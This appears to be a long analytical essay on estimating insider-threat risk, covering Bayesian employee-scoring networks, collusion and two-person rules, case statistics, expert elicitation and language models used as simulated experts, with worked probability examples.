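In a 2017 review from Delft of 17 standard Bayesian network models in cyber security, Chockalingam and colleagues found that such networks were "noticeably used" for problems involving malicious insiders. Four of the models dealt with insiders, one dealt specifically with outsiders, and most did not specify a type of attacker. The reviewers suggest that the literature on insiders describes many characteristics that can be turned into nodes. It doesn't supply the probabilities, however, and eleven of the models relied entirely on expert knowledge for their conditional probability tables. Eight had no validation.

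The best documented insider network comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center. In *Identifying at-Risk Employees*, Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues (2010) connect one node for an employee's risk to 12 behaviors that a manager might observe, such as disgruntlement, trouble managing anger, disregard for authority, stress, self-centeredness and absenteeism. Two personnel specialists estimated how often each occurs. They put severe disgruntlement at 2.5% of employees a year, with a weight of 0.40 in judging risk, and extreme self-centeredness at 10%, with a weight of 0.18.

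Twelve true-or-false indicators have 4,096 combinations, too many for anyone to judge one by one. Instead, the two specialists rated 110 invented employees with up to five indicators each, and an algorithm filled in the rest of the table. In a first check, they rated 61 cases, and the network matched their ratings with an R² of 0.920, meaning it accounted for 92% of the variation. Because the network was built from the same two people's ratings, this result mainly shows that the algorithm had learned their opinions.

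The main test used ten other laboratory staff, nine from personnel and one line manager. Each sorted 24 written cases into up to ten piles, from no concern to highest concern. Greitzer and colleagues then trained each model on nine people's ratings and used it to predict the tenth's, repeating this for each person.

| Model | R² with the raters |
|---|---|
| Counting the indicators | 0.253 |
| Weighted sum (linear regression) | 0.592 |
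| Bayesian network | 0.598 |
| Neural network | 0.606 |

Weighting the indicators helped a great deal, but the Bayesian network did no better than a weighted sum. Greitzer and colleagues still prefer the network, mainly because it handles missing information by using how common each indicator is.

The raters often agreed, but on a 100-point scale, one gave a withdrawn, stressed employee a 1 and another gave the same employee a 74. Each rater also had to put someone in the lowest pile and someone in the "highest concern" pile, even if they thought all 24 employees were harmless. The scores therefore measure relative concern and can't be probabilities.

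Later tests had similar results. According to a seminar talk by Greitzer (2022), experts ranked 57 hypothetical cases, and a Bayesian model reached an R² of 0.53, compared with 0.26 for counting indicators. A manipulative employee with a big ego and a callous manner ranked 47th in severity. One who was manipulative, worked unusual hours and had tried to use privileges they didn't have ranked 14th, although the indicators in the two cases added up to almost the same score. So the experts considered how indicators combine, which a sum of weights misses. Elmrabit's network, which adds technical and organizational factors, reached an R² of about 0.87 on 61 cases from one organization. Its data came from a survey of volunteers, and a malicious insider has little reason to volunteer or to answer honestly.

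### What the score is a probability of

In all these tests, the models predict what experts think. A model can agree with the experts and still be wrong about real insiders, because the experts may share the same mistaken picture of what an insider looks like. In *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure*, Greitzer, Purl and colleagues make no judgment about their experts' accuracy, and they write that proper validation would mean collecting scores for several years and then comparing them with what employees actually did. Nobody could have made that comparison for theft of AI model weights from public records, because there was no confirmed public case as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

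Reading the scores as probabilities leads to absurd results. The laboratory's specialists assumed a workforce of about 4,000, so if 2.5% are severely disgruntled, that is 100 people a year. If the weight of 0.40 were each person's probability of an attack, the laboratory would have 40 attacks a year on average from this group alone.

Suppose instead that the laboratory has one insider attack every ten years and that disgruntled employees are ten times as likely to attack as their colleagues. A disgruntled employee attacks in a given year with probability 0.0002, and four out of five attacks come from people who aren't disgruntled. If a quarter of attacks aim at a particular set of files and half of those succeed, a given disgruntled employee with access steals the files that year with probability 0.000025, or one in 40,000, but could still be at the top of the ranking.

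Greitzer and colleagues cite a study of insiders in which 85% had a grievance before they attacked. That figure is the probability of a grievance given an attack, but an attack graph needs the probability of an attack given a grievance, which is far smaller because grievances are much more common than attacks.

The indicators may also suit a different crime from the one being modeled. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) separates theft of intellectual property, including source code, from fraud and other harmful acts. Greitzer and colleagues cite research that associated financial changes with espionage, and strained relationships, substance abuse and job changes with sabotage. Their own list includes anger, confrontation and disgruntlement but nothing about money. A spy hired under a false identity has good reason to be punctual and pleasant, and would probably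 get a low score.

### Objections to scoring staff, and the replies

Nearly everyone such a system scores is innocent. Greitzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that honest staff would take offense if they learned of the monitoring. But they say the scores are only leads for people to follow up, that a team of managers, personnel staff and security officers should make the decisions, and that no score should be the sole reason for a sanction. They also argue that early attention can help an employee before a bad situation gets worse.

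The threshold determines how many people would come under closer observation. The scores from the laboratory's network have a clear gap, and every employee who scores above it has at least one of five serious indicators. Greitzer and colleagues suggest that this gap could serve as a natural threshold. By the specialists' estimates, at least 300 of 4,000 employees would cross it in a year, or about 800 if the five indicators were independent. The newer method with hidden states does better but could still flag many honest people. If its false positive rate applies per employee and one person among 4,000 is planning a theft, the company would flag up to 64 honest people and have at most a 28% chance of flagging the thief in time. Gelman and colleagues worry that too many alerts can hide the few that matter.

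Some of the indicators concern employees' private lives. A German data protection authority fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million for keeping records on the health, time off and family problems of employees in Nuremberg. These records resemble the laboratory's indicators for stress, absenteeism and personal issues. The French authority fined Amazon's logistics company €32 million for monitoring warehouse workers through their handheld scanners. The United States is more permissive, but a law Maine enacted in 2026 requires employers to notify staff of monitoring and specify its purpose. Greitzer and colleagues argue in response to privacy concerns that monitoring should be open and that the data should come from normal performance reviews. They also avoid clinical tests, which American disability law restricts, though a manager's note that someone seems unable to cope comes close to a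 diagnosis.

H&M's records came to light because a network drive accidentally exposed them. If a file of staff scores leaked the same way, it would give a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service a list of the unhappiest employees with access.

Bias is another objection. *New Paper Addresses Bias and Insider Threat Programs* (2022), from INSA, an American association for the intelligence and national security community, attributes it to the people who run such programs, hiring practices, and how programs select and weight data. The paper itself (INSA, 2022) adds that unrepresentative data also make the results less accurate. Greitzer and colleagues argue that a model at least applies the same weights to everyone. But managers enter the observations, and if a manager calls one employee "confrontational" for behavior that would pass as confident in another, the model consistently reproduces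 that unfairness. Contractors and remote staff pose a related problem because many of these indicators depend on interactions with co-workers, as Chockalingam and colleagues point out.

Scoring employees for insider risk may increase that risk. Greitzer and colleagues cite research in which monitored employees became less committed and sometimes retaliated. In *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection*, sustained interventions make a user feel worse off and more willing to take risks. This creates a loop from the score to the employer's reaction, to the employee's resentment and back to the score. A Bayesian network can't contain loops, so the analyst needs separate nodes for each period. Greitzer and colleagues also say that employees accept monitoring better when the employer explains it and applies it evenly, and they warn that too little attention can encourage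 insiders.

A company that only wants the probability of a theft doesn't need to score individuals. In the example with 10 administrators and 190 engineers, the total of 0.014 depends on how many people have each role and on the average probability of intent within it. Knowing which engineer is unhappiest would change the total only if the company acted on it. The company can also reduce access without judging anyone's character, which protects it against a spy who seems content as well as an angry engineer.

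## Collusion and the two-person rule

A company can also require a second authorized person to approve each use of a target. Under this two-person rule, an engineer who wants to copy protected files needs a colleague's approval, so an insider acting alone should fail. In a Bayesian attack graph, "the insider copies the files" becomes an AND node whose parents are "an insider requests the copy" and "a second person approves it".

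The first parent takes the probability that an employee turns malicious, which the earlier examples set at an invented 0.0005 per employee per year. The second parent needs the probability that somebody approves given that an insider has asked, which can be hundreds of times larger. Using 0.0005 for both parents and multiplying gives 0.00000025, or one in four million, which is the chance that two particular people both turn malicious in the same year if neither influences the other.

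Many security specialists also discount the threat from groups of insiders. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a survey of nuclear security experts in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat and none said the same of several insiders. Yet two of the cases they chose to illustrate other mistakes involved pairs of insiders.

### Four ways to get a second approval

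The person who approves a thief's request may or may not know that it is a theft.

| Second approver | Knows it is a theft | Collusion | What the probability depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another insider who decided to steal independently | yes | yes | How many people have access, and how often any of them turns malicious |
| Colleague whom the first insider recruits | yes | yes | Friendship, money, and the risk that the colleague reports the offer |
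| Colleague whom the first insider deceives | no | no | How believable the request is |
| Colleague who approves by habit | no | no | Workload, and how rarely anyone refuses a request |

"A second person approves it" is therefore an OR node with four parents, and each parent's probability is conditional on the first insider's request. Even the independent insider's approval depends partly on the first insider, because two people who have each decided to steal still have to find each other, and asking around is dangerous.

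A thief who has a colleague's login can approve the request without involving a second person. That attack path belongs with the shared credentials discussed earlier.

### Twenty people with access

Suppose 20 people can request or approve a copy, and each acts for an attacker in a given year with probability 0.0005. At least one of them does so with probability $1-0.9995^{20}$, or 0.00995. To find the probability that two or more do so independently, the analyst also subtracts the probability of exactly one:

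$$1-0.9995^{20}-20\times 0.0005\times 0.9995^{19}\approx 0.00005$$

On these numbers, the two-person rule reduces the yearly risk by a factor of about 200.

If a lone insider recruits a colleague with probability 0.1, the probability that two people collude rises from 0.00005 to about 0.001, roughly twenty times higher, and the rule reduces the risk only by a factor of ten. The graph can represent this with a recruitment edge from "the team contains an insider" to "a second insider will approve". The second node has a probability of 0 without a first insider and about 0.10 with one. Using two nodes for the whole team avoids the loops that would appear if Alice could recruit Bob and Bob could recruit Alice.

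The 0.1 combines several events. Suppose a colleague accepts an offer to collude with probability 0.1, reports it with probability 0.3, and otherwise refuses without reporting it. An insider who asks one colleague succeeds with probability 0.1. An insider who keeps asking colleagues until one accepts or reports the offer succeeds with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 and is reported with probability 0.75.

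Real colleagues may report less often than this. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it, though the rules required them to. *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a RAND study of 62 crimes, includes a ring of baggage handlers who smuggled cocaine and intimidated co-workers who knew about it.

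Hoffman and colleagues found that insiders tended to seek help from people they already knew, and that nearly all conspiracies among insiders were between co-workers. In one case, a guard captain at an armored-car company used his position to get his son hired under an alias, and the two then robbed one of the company's vehicles.

This affects how a company should choose the second approver. Suppose the 0.1 comes entirely from one close friend. If the requester picks the approver, they can always pick the friend. If the company picks one of the 19 colleagues at random, the friend is chosen with probability 1/19, and the chance of approval by a recruited colleague falls to about 0.005 per request. An insider who can make 19 requests unnoticed has a 0.64 chance of drawing the friend at least once, so random selection also needs a limit on repeated requests.

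### One recruiter behind both insiders

Two people may also collude because the same outsider got to both of them. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault took two managers. As Bunn and Sagan recount, the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him.)

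Suppose such a gang attacks a given bank with probability 0.001 a year, and each manager then gives in with probability 0.8. Each manager's yearly probability of helping a gang is 0.0008, and multiplying the two managers' probabilities gives 0.00000064 for both helping. The correct probability is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.00064, a thousand times higher. The gang is a common cause, so the graph needs a node for it with an arrow to each manager.

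The same correction applies to the team of 20. Suppose a foreign intelligence service tries to recruit the team with probability 0.02 a year, each member then agrees with probability 0.025, and nobody turns malicious otherwise. Each person's average probability of turning malicious is still 0.0005 a year. The probability of at least one insider falls slightly, from 0.00995 to 0.0079, but the probability of two or more rises from 0.00005 to 0.0018. If a lone insider can also recruit a colleague with probability 0.1, the probability of two or more rises to 0.0024. An analyst who uses both corrections should let the 0.1 cover only recruitment by the first insider, because otherwise the model counts the outsider's recruitment twice.

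A shared grievance could have the same effect. In June 1984 the Indian government sent forces against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple in Amritsar, and that October two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards assassinated her. But in *Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities from Insiders*, a 1980 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Mullen, Davidson and Jones found that most of the theft conspiracies they examined were for money, and none were motivated by revenge, disgruntlement or ideology. The most important common cause to include in a graph about theft is therefore someone who can pay the insiders, while a node for a shared grievance makes more sense in a graph about sabotage.

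### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a standard way to handle shared failures. A plant may install two pressure sensors so that one still works if the other breaks, but one mistake in calibration can disable both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, describe the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides a component's failure rate $\lambda$ into an independent part and a shared part:

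$$\lambda=(1-\beta)\lambda+\beta\lambda$$

Here $\beta$ is the fraction of a component's failures that share a cause and disable all the components together. If each of two sensors fails with probability $q$, both fail with probability about $\beta q+((1-\beta)q)^2$. With $q=0.01$ and $\beta=0.05$, that is 0.0006, six times the 0.0001 for independent sensors. One common industrial checklist gives sensors a $\beta$ between 1% and 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its questions are ambiguous and its scores somewhat arbitrary.

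For two particular employees with $q=0.0005$ and $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives 0.00005, which is 200 times the naive product and corrects the worst of the error. The model corrects much less of the error for a team of 20, where it gives a probability of about 0.00009 for two or more insiders, less than a tenth of the figure with recruitment. The shared event has a probability of 0.00005 however large the team is, and it turns all 20 malicious at once. With recruitment, any of the 20 can start the collusion and needs only one partner.

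The analogy fails because components do not recruit each other. Rausand and Lundteigen quote a 1980 definition of common-cause failure that explicitly excludes cascading failures, in which one failure causes the next. Recruitment is a cascade, so an engineer following this definition would leave it out of $\beta$. People also differ from broken sensors in that an insider can choose the colleague most likely to agree, and that colleague can report the offer, which makes the theft less likely to succeed.

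The distinction between a root cause and a coupling factor, a shared property that exposes several components to the same cause, does carry over to people. The root cause might be a recruiter, and the coupling factor might be that both approvers work for the same manager or have the same friends. A company can't do much about the recruiter, but it can choose approvers from different teams.

### How often insiders have accomplices

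Four collections of cases record how many people took part.

| Source | What it counts | Second insider | Any accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullen and colleagues | Insider thefts, none later than 1980 | 30% | – |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 62 crimes resembling possible attacks on nuclear facilities | 32% | 71% |
| Software Engineering Institute | Malicious insiders, mostly in US federal criminal cases | 13% | 30% |
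| ACFE | Frauds by people against their own organizations | about 24% | 49% |

The third row comes from *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute's own percentages are lower (11.5% for a second insider) because they include 123 people for whom the answer is unknown. The institute also counts people rather than cases, so a pair of thieves appears twice. If every insider who colluded with another insider worked in a pair, and both members are in the database, only about 7% of the cases had a second insider.

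The last row comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026), a global study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Of these frauds, 49% had more than one perpetrator, but only 48% of the accomplices were other employees. The rest were mostly vendors and customers, who couldn't have given an internal approval. The 24% is 0.49 × 0.48, which assumes one kind of accomplice per case. The frauds also include bribery, which takes two people.

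Bunn and Sagan write that insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in the RAND database. But in the RAND study, 12 of the 62 crimes (19%) were insider conspiracies. Another eight involved several insiders working with outsiders, and together the two groups make up the 32% in the table.

These figures vary a lot, but all are too high to be consistent with independence. In the team of 20, if nobody influenced anybody else, only 0.5% of the years with an insider would have a second one. Even the 7% figure is more than ten times that.

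Like the breach statistics for stolen credentials, these percentages cover only cases that happened and were discovered, so they don't give the probability on a recruitment edge. Suppose 100 insiders want to steal and 10 of them recruit a colleague. If pairs succeed with probability 0.9 and lone thieves with probability 0.3, there are 9 thefts by pairs and 27 by individuals, so a quarter of the thefts involve a second insider even though only a tenth of the insiders recruited anyone. Detection could raise or lower that share, since a larger group has more people who might talk but also more who can cover up. In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. This fits the idea that accomplices help a scheme succeed, though larger schemes may just need more people.

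Security also changes the share of thefts that involve collusion. Mullen and colleagues rated how closely each organization's safeguards resembled those of the nuclear industry, and found collusion in 39% of thefts under strong safeguards and 23% under weak ones. They suggest that stronger safeguards forced insiders to conspire. But even without extra recruitment, the share would rise from 23% to 39% if strong safeguards stopped about half of the lone thieves and none of the groups. With so few cases, chance could also explain part of the difference.

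If Mullen and colleagues are right, recruitment rates from ordinary companies underestimate recruitment at a company with a two-person rule, because most of the insiders there didn't need a partner. The evidence on information theft has the same problem. Lone thieves in their study took money and information more often than material, while groups more often took material. Copying a document usually takes one person unless a rule requires two.

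### Approvals that nobody checks

An insider can get past the two-person rule without an accomplice by deceiving the second person or relying on their habit of approving requests. Relying on habit may be easiest, because an insider whose ordinary-looking request is refused can call it a mistake, while one who tries to recruit a colleague reveals the plan.

The approver has little reason to look closely. If the team of 20 makes 1,000 requests a year and an insider makes a malicious one about once a century, about one request in 100,000 is malicious. Someone who approves every request without reading it will probably never see any harm result.

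Guards have behaved this way with alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and reached a building that held weapons-grade uranium. They set off several detectors, but a new system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them, according to Bunn and Sagan. The guards and the approver are both looking for a rare event among many harmless ones, though ignoring an alarm is not quite the same as approving a request.

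Two-person rules also lapse. Hoffman and colleagues describe a Nevada bank whose policy said that no employee could open the vault alone. The bank didn't enforce it, and a supervisor emptied the vault one night. They also found six companies whose security procedures existed only in theory. Mullen and colleagues put inconsistent application of procedures first among the weaknesses that let insiders succeed, followed by failure to separate and rotate duties. These studies show that checks fail, but not how often, because they collected crimes and didn't count the times a second person checked properly and refused.

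An analyst therefore has to invent the number. Suppose that, given a first insider, a colleague falls for a false explanation with probability 0.1 and an approver signs without checking with probability 0.2, and that the four routes are independent.

| Route to the second approval | Probability, given a first insider | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second insider | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
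| Recruited colleague | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Deceived colleague | 0.10 | 0.0010 |
| Approval by habit | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| At least one of these | 0.36 | 0.0035 |

The two-person rule now reduces the yearly risk from 0.00995 to 0.0035, a factor of about three. A graph that included only collusion would account for less than a third of the remaining risk.

Requiring a third person may not help much, because approvers tend to stop checking at the same time. Bunn and Sagan write that managers are often tempted to tell staff to bend security rules to meet a deadline. Suppose such pressure exists 20% of the time, and that an approver signs without checking with probability 0.8 under pressure and 0.05 otherwise. Each approver's average probability of signing without checking is still 0.2. If two approvers were independent, both would sign without checking with probability 0.04, but the shared pressure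 raises this to 0.13.

An insider can also wait for such a moment. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, staff had to walk through an American and a Russian radiation monitor on the way to and from a vault. Every Thursday, work in the building next door set off the American monitor, so the staff turned it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. The better monitor was off 20% of the time over a five-day week, but it was always off for a thief who knew to come on a Thursday. Similarly, if an approver never checks on Friday afternoons, an insider who knows this can wait until then, and the 0.2 in the table becomes 1.

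A company can measure the habit rate, unlike the chance that a colleague would accept a bribe. It can send its approvers requests they should refuse and count how many they approve, as in a phishing exercise. The approvers must not know about the test beforehand. At Y-12, years before the break-in, the security contractor told its guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The contractor received "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses.

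## Estimating rare and deliberate human acts

A company can send its approvers test requests, but it can't test in the same way whether an engineer would sell a file. Analysts get estimates for such acts from counts of past cases, from experts and, recently, from language models. These estimates often refer to different things, so an analyst has to work out what each one refers to before putting them into one graph.

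### What a probability has to specify

A probability for a human step needs four details: whom it covers, over what period, against which attacker, and whether it assumes that someone tries. In the earlier examples, the 0.0005 probability of betrayal covers one employee with access for one year and doesn't assume an attempt. The 0.4 probability of a successful theft by an engineer assumes that the engineer has decided to steal, so it has no period.

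Multiplying a probability per attempt by a probability per year gives a meaningless result. Suppose a theft requires an engineer's login and the approval of a corrupt colleague. The probability that a skilled attacker gets the login in one attempt is 0.3, and the probability that one of the approvers is corrupt in a given year is 0.01 (both figures are invented). The product, 0.003, is not a probability per attempt or per year. The yearly probability of theft depends on how often attackers try. The table assumes that a stolen login keeps working and that a corrupt approver is willing to help all year.

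| Attempts to get the login | Login stolen within the year | Theft within the year |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten years on average | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Exactly one a year | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Twenty a year | 0.999 | 0.010 |

The analyst's product is right only in the middle row.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) avoids this mistake by separating four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, five groups that each try twice a year, with a 0.02 probability of success per attempt, produce an average of 0.2 successes a year. The probability of at least one success in a year is then $1-e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.18.

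An estimated rate depends as much on the attacker as on the period it covers. CySeMoL's rates for deceiving employees assume a professional penetration tester with public tools, so they are presumably too low for an intelligence service.

### Counting past cases

The obvious estimate of the yearly probability of betrayal is the number of known cases divided by the person-years of opportunity, but both numbers are problematic.

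Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) point out in *Insider threat modeling* that many organizations keep insider attacks quiet unless the law makes them report, so the known cases are incomplete. Counts of spies also depend on whether the government prosecutes them. DHRA's *Espionage and Other Compromises of National Security 1975-2008*, a US Defense Department collection of case summaries, starts in 1975 because there had been relatively little active prosecution in the previous ten years. The government then decided to pursue spies aggressively again, and court cases rose to about ten a year, with a peak in 1985. An analyst counting court cases would have inferred a surge in spying even if the number of spies had stayed the same.

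Definitions also make a large difference to the estimated rate. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, analyzed 150 cases from public sources, or fewer than three a year. According to History News Network, they warned that government records contain more cases, which are classified. The Cato Institute (2021), an American think tank, counted 1,485 spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, of whom 583 were native-born Americans. That is about 19 native-born spies a year, seven times Herbig and Wiskoff's rate. Part of the gap must arise because the Cato Institute included commercial espionage.

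The institute also calculated that a native-born American had a chance of about 1 in 13.1 million per year of committing espionage and being identified. Nearly all of those Americans had no access to secrets worth stealing. If, for illustration, 1% of them had access and all the spies came from that group, the rate among people with access was about 1 in 131,000 per year. The 0.0005 in the earlier examples is about 65 times that rate.

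Most collections of insider cases lack the denominator needed to calculate how often insiders attack. Carnegie Mellon's database contains malicious insiders but not the far larger number of employees with the same access who did nothing malicious. Verizon's breach reports count breaches but not the employees who could have caused one.

Correcting the observed rate of insider theft for undetected cases requires a guess, because nobody knows what share of thieves the authorities catch. If they catch one in four, the true rate is four times the observed one. The thieves who get away are probably more skilled, so a sample of caught insiders makes insiders look less skilled than they are.

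The analyst also has to choose a reference class, the group whose record stands in for the people in the graph. The Cato Institute's rate for native-born Americans is about 0.00000008 a year. The DTEX figure of 15% for departing employees is about two million times higher. Neither group fits an engineer with access to a valuable file, because most native-born Americans have no such access and the DTEX group contains only people who are leaving. A narrower class fits better but contains fewer cases, often none.

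### When there are no known cases

A company that has never caught an insider can still put a limit on how common they are. Suppose it has had 400 employees with access for five years, which makes 2,000 person-years, and knows of no theft. If each person steals at a rate of $r$ per year, independently, the probability of no thefts is $e^{-2000r}$. This falls to 0.05 when

$$r=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{2000}\approx\frac{3}{2000}=0.0015$$

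If no events occur in $n$ person-years, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. At any higher rate, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. For a team of 20 people, a rate of 0.0015 thefts per person-year means a yearly probability of $1-e^{-0.03}$, or about 3%, that somebody steals.

The 0.0015 is an upper limit and shouldn't go into the graph as a best estimate, because the clean record also fits much lower rates. If the true rate were 0.0005, the company would still have a clean record with probability $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, so five clean years are only weak evidence against that rate. Lowering the upper limit to 0.0005 would take 6,000 clean person-years.

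The analyst can get a best estimate by combining the record with a prior opinion. Suppose the prior estimate is 0.0005 thefts per person-year, weighted as if the analyst had already seen one theft in 2,000 person-years. Adding a record of 2,000 person-years with no theft lowers the estimate to one in 4,000, or 0.00025. This is the standard Bayesian update for a gamma prior. With so little data, the result unavoidably depends heavily on the prior.

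The rule of three also assumes that the company would have noticed every theft. If it notices only half of thefts, the limit doubles to 0.003, and the yearly figure for the team of 20 rises to about 6%.

Another assumption is that employees act independently. A foreign recruiter who targets the company could influence many of them at once, and 400 employees who never met such a recruiter provide very little evidence about what would happen if one came. The company has only five observations of events that affect it as a whole, one for each year. Five years without such an event put the 95% upper limit on its yearly probability at $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or 0.45.

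### Asking experts

When records are insufficient, analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and one assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts.

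Murray and colleagues used a variant of this method to model ransomware attacks on small companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. After a discussion, they estimated again. There were ten quantities and five levels of AI capability, so each expert needed to supply 50 sets of numbers.

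Experts differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and Roger Cooke's "classical model" measures this with test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern by chance at least as much as the expert did.

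Here are three invented experts who answered 20 test questions.

| Expert | True answer below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Clara | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 |

Clara's ranges should have contained about 18 of the 20 answers but contained only 8. Cooke's method weights each expert in proportion to their calibration score times an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and it can drop experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff. If all three experts give equally narrow ranges, the weights are 0.79 for Ana, 0.21 for Ben and almost zero for Clara.

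Suppose the three experts now estimate the probability that an engineer accepts an offered bribe, and say 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30. The simple average is 0.12, while the weighted average is 0.026. Cooke's method combines the experts' whole distributions, but the effect is similar. By contrast, in a study of ice sheets and sea levels that Lorenz and Fritz describe, the weighted median for 2050 was close to the unweighted one.

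CySeMoL's developers used Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions with known answers, for technical attack steps. Such questions are much harder to write for betrayal. An analyst could ask about click rates in phishing exercises, but an expert who estimates those well may know nothing about bribery. Murray and colleagues gave their nine experts equal weight.

Their experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the probability that a step succeeds. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 1. But an analyst needs the numbers of attackers and attempts to convert the probability that an attempt succeeds into a yearly probability, and the experts were least helpful on these numbers, which also have the weakest records.

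The experts also varied in how they expressed doubt. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline figure in the question and gave an estimate three times lower, though AI help was supposed to raise the figure.

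A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about SaferAI's approach, guessed that asking experts directly for the yearly risk would work better than asking them about each step. The commenter has a point, because errors multiply across steps. If an expert overestimates the probability of each of four steps by 50%, the total is about five times too high. But a direct estimate doesn't show which defense would help. An analyst can ask both ways and, if the answers differ widely, look for a wrong step or a missing route.

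### Methods built for mistakes

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make errors in tasks such as reading a gauge or following a checklist. It developed largely in the nuclear industry, where engineers needed probabilities of operator errors as well as pump failures. The error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. The analyst starts with a typical value for the task and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress or unclear instructions. For example, if the typical value is 0.01, factors of 2 for stress and 5 for unclear instructions give 0.1.

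THERP, a method that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in 1983, also has a rule for people whose errors are linked. If a second checker alone would miss a problem with probability $N$, that probability rises to $(1+6N)/7$ under "moderate" dependence and $(1+N)/2$ under "high" dependence once the first checker has missed it. In the earlier example of approvers who sign without looking when a deadline is near, each did so with probability 0.2 on average. THERP's rule for high dependence gives 0.6 for the second approver once the first has signed without looking, close to the 0.65 that follows from the shared deadline. An analyst who knows that approvers' errors are linked, but not how, can get a reasonable figure from the rule.

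These methods suit an approver who signs by habit, or a help-desk employee who skips an identity check. Betrayal doesn't fit because it has no natural count of opportunities. An engineer with access could steal on any of 250 workdays, so a yearly probability of 0.0005 becomes 0.000002 per day, a rate nobody could check. The multiplying factors are also wrong. Stress makes mistakes more likely, but a spy who took the job to steal may be calm.

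Deception falls between an honest mistake and a deliberate act. The employee makes an honest mistake, but the attacker arranges the conditions for it, for example by calling with an invented emergency. The analyst should therefore use the factors for bad conditions instead of the average ones.

### Language models as estimators

SaferAI's nine models need thousands of estimates, too many for nine experts. Murray and colleagues therefore also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They could compare the two sets of answers for the ransomware model. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Together, these differences made the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk more than ten times the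 language model's in some cases.

The models include phishing and the purchase of stolen credentials, but none of the nine scenarios is about an insider. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so they based their estimates of how much AI helps a phisher on the AI's performance in hacking tests, which measure a different skill. They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

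*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lists four checks that the language model's developers ran before relying on it. Only the first compared the model's answers with known facts, by testing whether it could predict how long human teams needed for hacking tasks. The other three tested whether its risk estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks an AI could solve, whether they moved in the right direction when the attacker or the defender became stronger, and whether their trends matched those of human experts.

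Lorenz and Fritz ran a stricter test, asking panels of five simulated experts to predict how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks where the true rates are known. Panels simulated with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the other agents' average success rate was off by 12 to 20 points. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. An analyst who uses such a range in a graph should widen it considerably.

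The panels did well because they knew which AI agents they were judging, and nobody can give them equivalent information about a potential thief. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation between the panels' estimates and the true rates within each task fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another.

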